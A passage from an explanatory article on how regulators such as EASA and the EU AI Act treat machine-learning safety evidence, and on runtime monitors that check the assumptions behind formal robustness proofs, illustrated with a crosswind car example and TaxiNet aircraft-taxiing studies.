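Regulators generally ask for a body of evidence, which can include a proof. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist people, and extended it in 2024 to systems that work more closely with them. EASA asks developers to define a system's operating conditions, show that their data cover those conditions, and verify that the trained model is stable and robust. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, concerns the process of developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning.

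ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but it doesn't set a perturbation size that every network must withstand.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions adversarial examples and poisoned training data but does not require proofs. It does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws. Legislators must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those laws.

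No regulator approved any of the systems in these studies even partly on the basis of such a proof. The ACAS Xu networks were an early prototype, Boeing's taxiing system was experimental, and the dosing device exists only as a model.

### Checking assumptions in service

A system can monitor some of a proof's assumptions while it runs. In the crosswind example, the car knows its sensor readings and its last command, so it can calculate

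r = m₃ − 2m₂ + m₁ − c.

In the model, r equals s + e₃ − 2e₂ + e₁, so it lies between −2 and 2 if the wind and the sensor stay within their limits. A value outside that range proves that at least one assumption is false.

A value inside the range proves much less. If the wind shifts by 1.5 and the sensor errors are small, r stays below 2 and the monitor raises no alarm. A constant sensor error cancels out. Suppose the sensor always places the car 1 metre to the left of its true position. The car could then drift almost 0.25 metres off the right side of the road while the reading was still less than 2.25 metres from the centre. To detect this, the car would need an independent measurement, such as a map position or a reading from another sensor.

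Some of a proof's assumptions are about the future. An aircraft can easily check that its own speed is within the range the proof covers. But if the proof assumes that the intruder will fly straight, a monitor can detect a turn only after it has begun, and the proof does not establish what the aircraft should do next.

Monitors can also check the network itself. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds one to a TaxiNet model to track the sequence of the network's estimates. Such a monitor does not need the true position, so it can run in service, but it cannot detect a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

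The guard in the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues has a similar weakness. It raised the accuracy of the heading estimates from 70% to 76%, so about a quarter of those it accepted were still wrong. Its patterns come from errors in past images and may not match new kinds of error. A fall in the share of accepted images would suggest that conditions had changed, but a steady share would not show that the network was still accurate, because nobody labels the images in service.

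An alarm also has to give the system or a person enough time to respond, which it did not do in the Tesla incidents under investigation in the United States.
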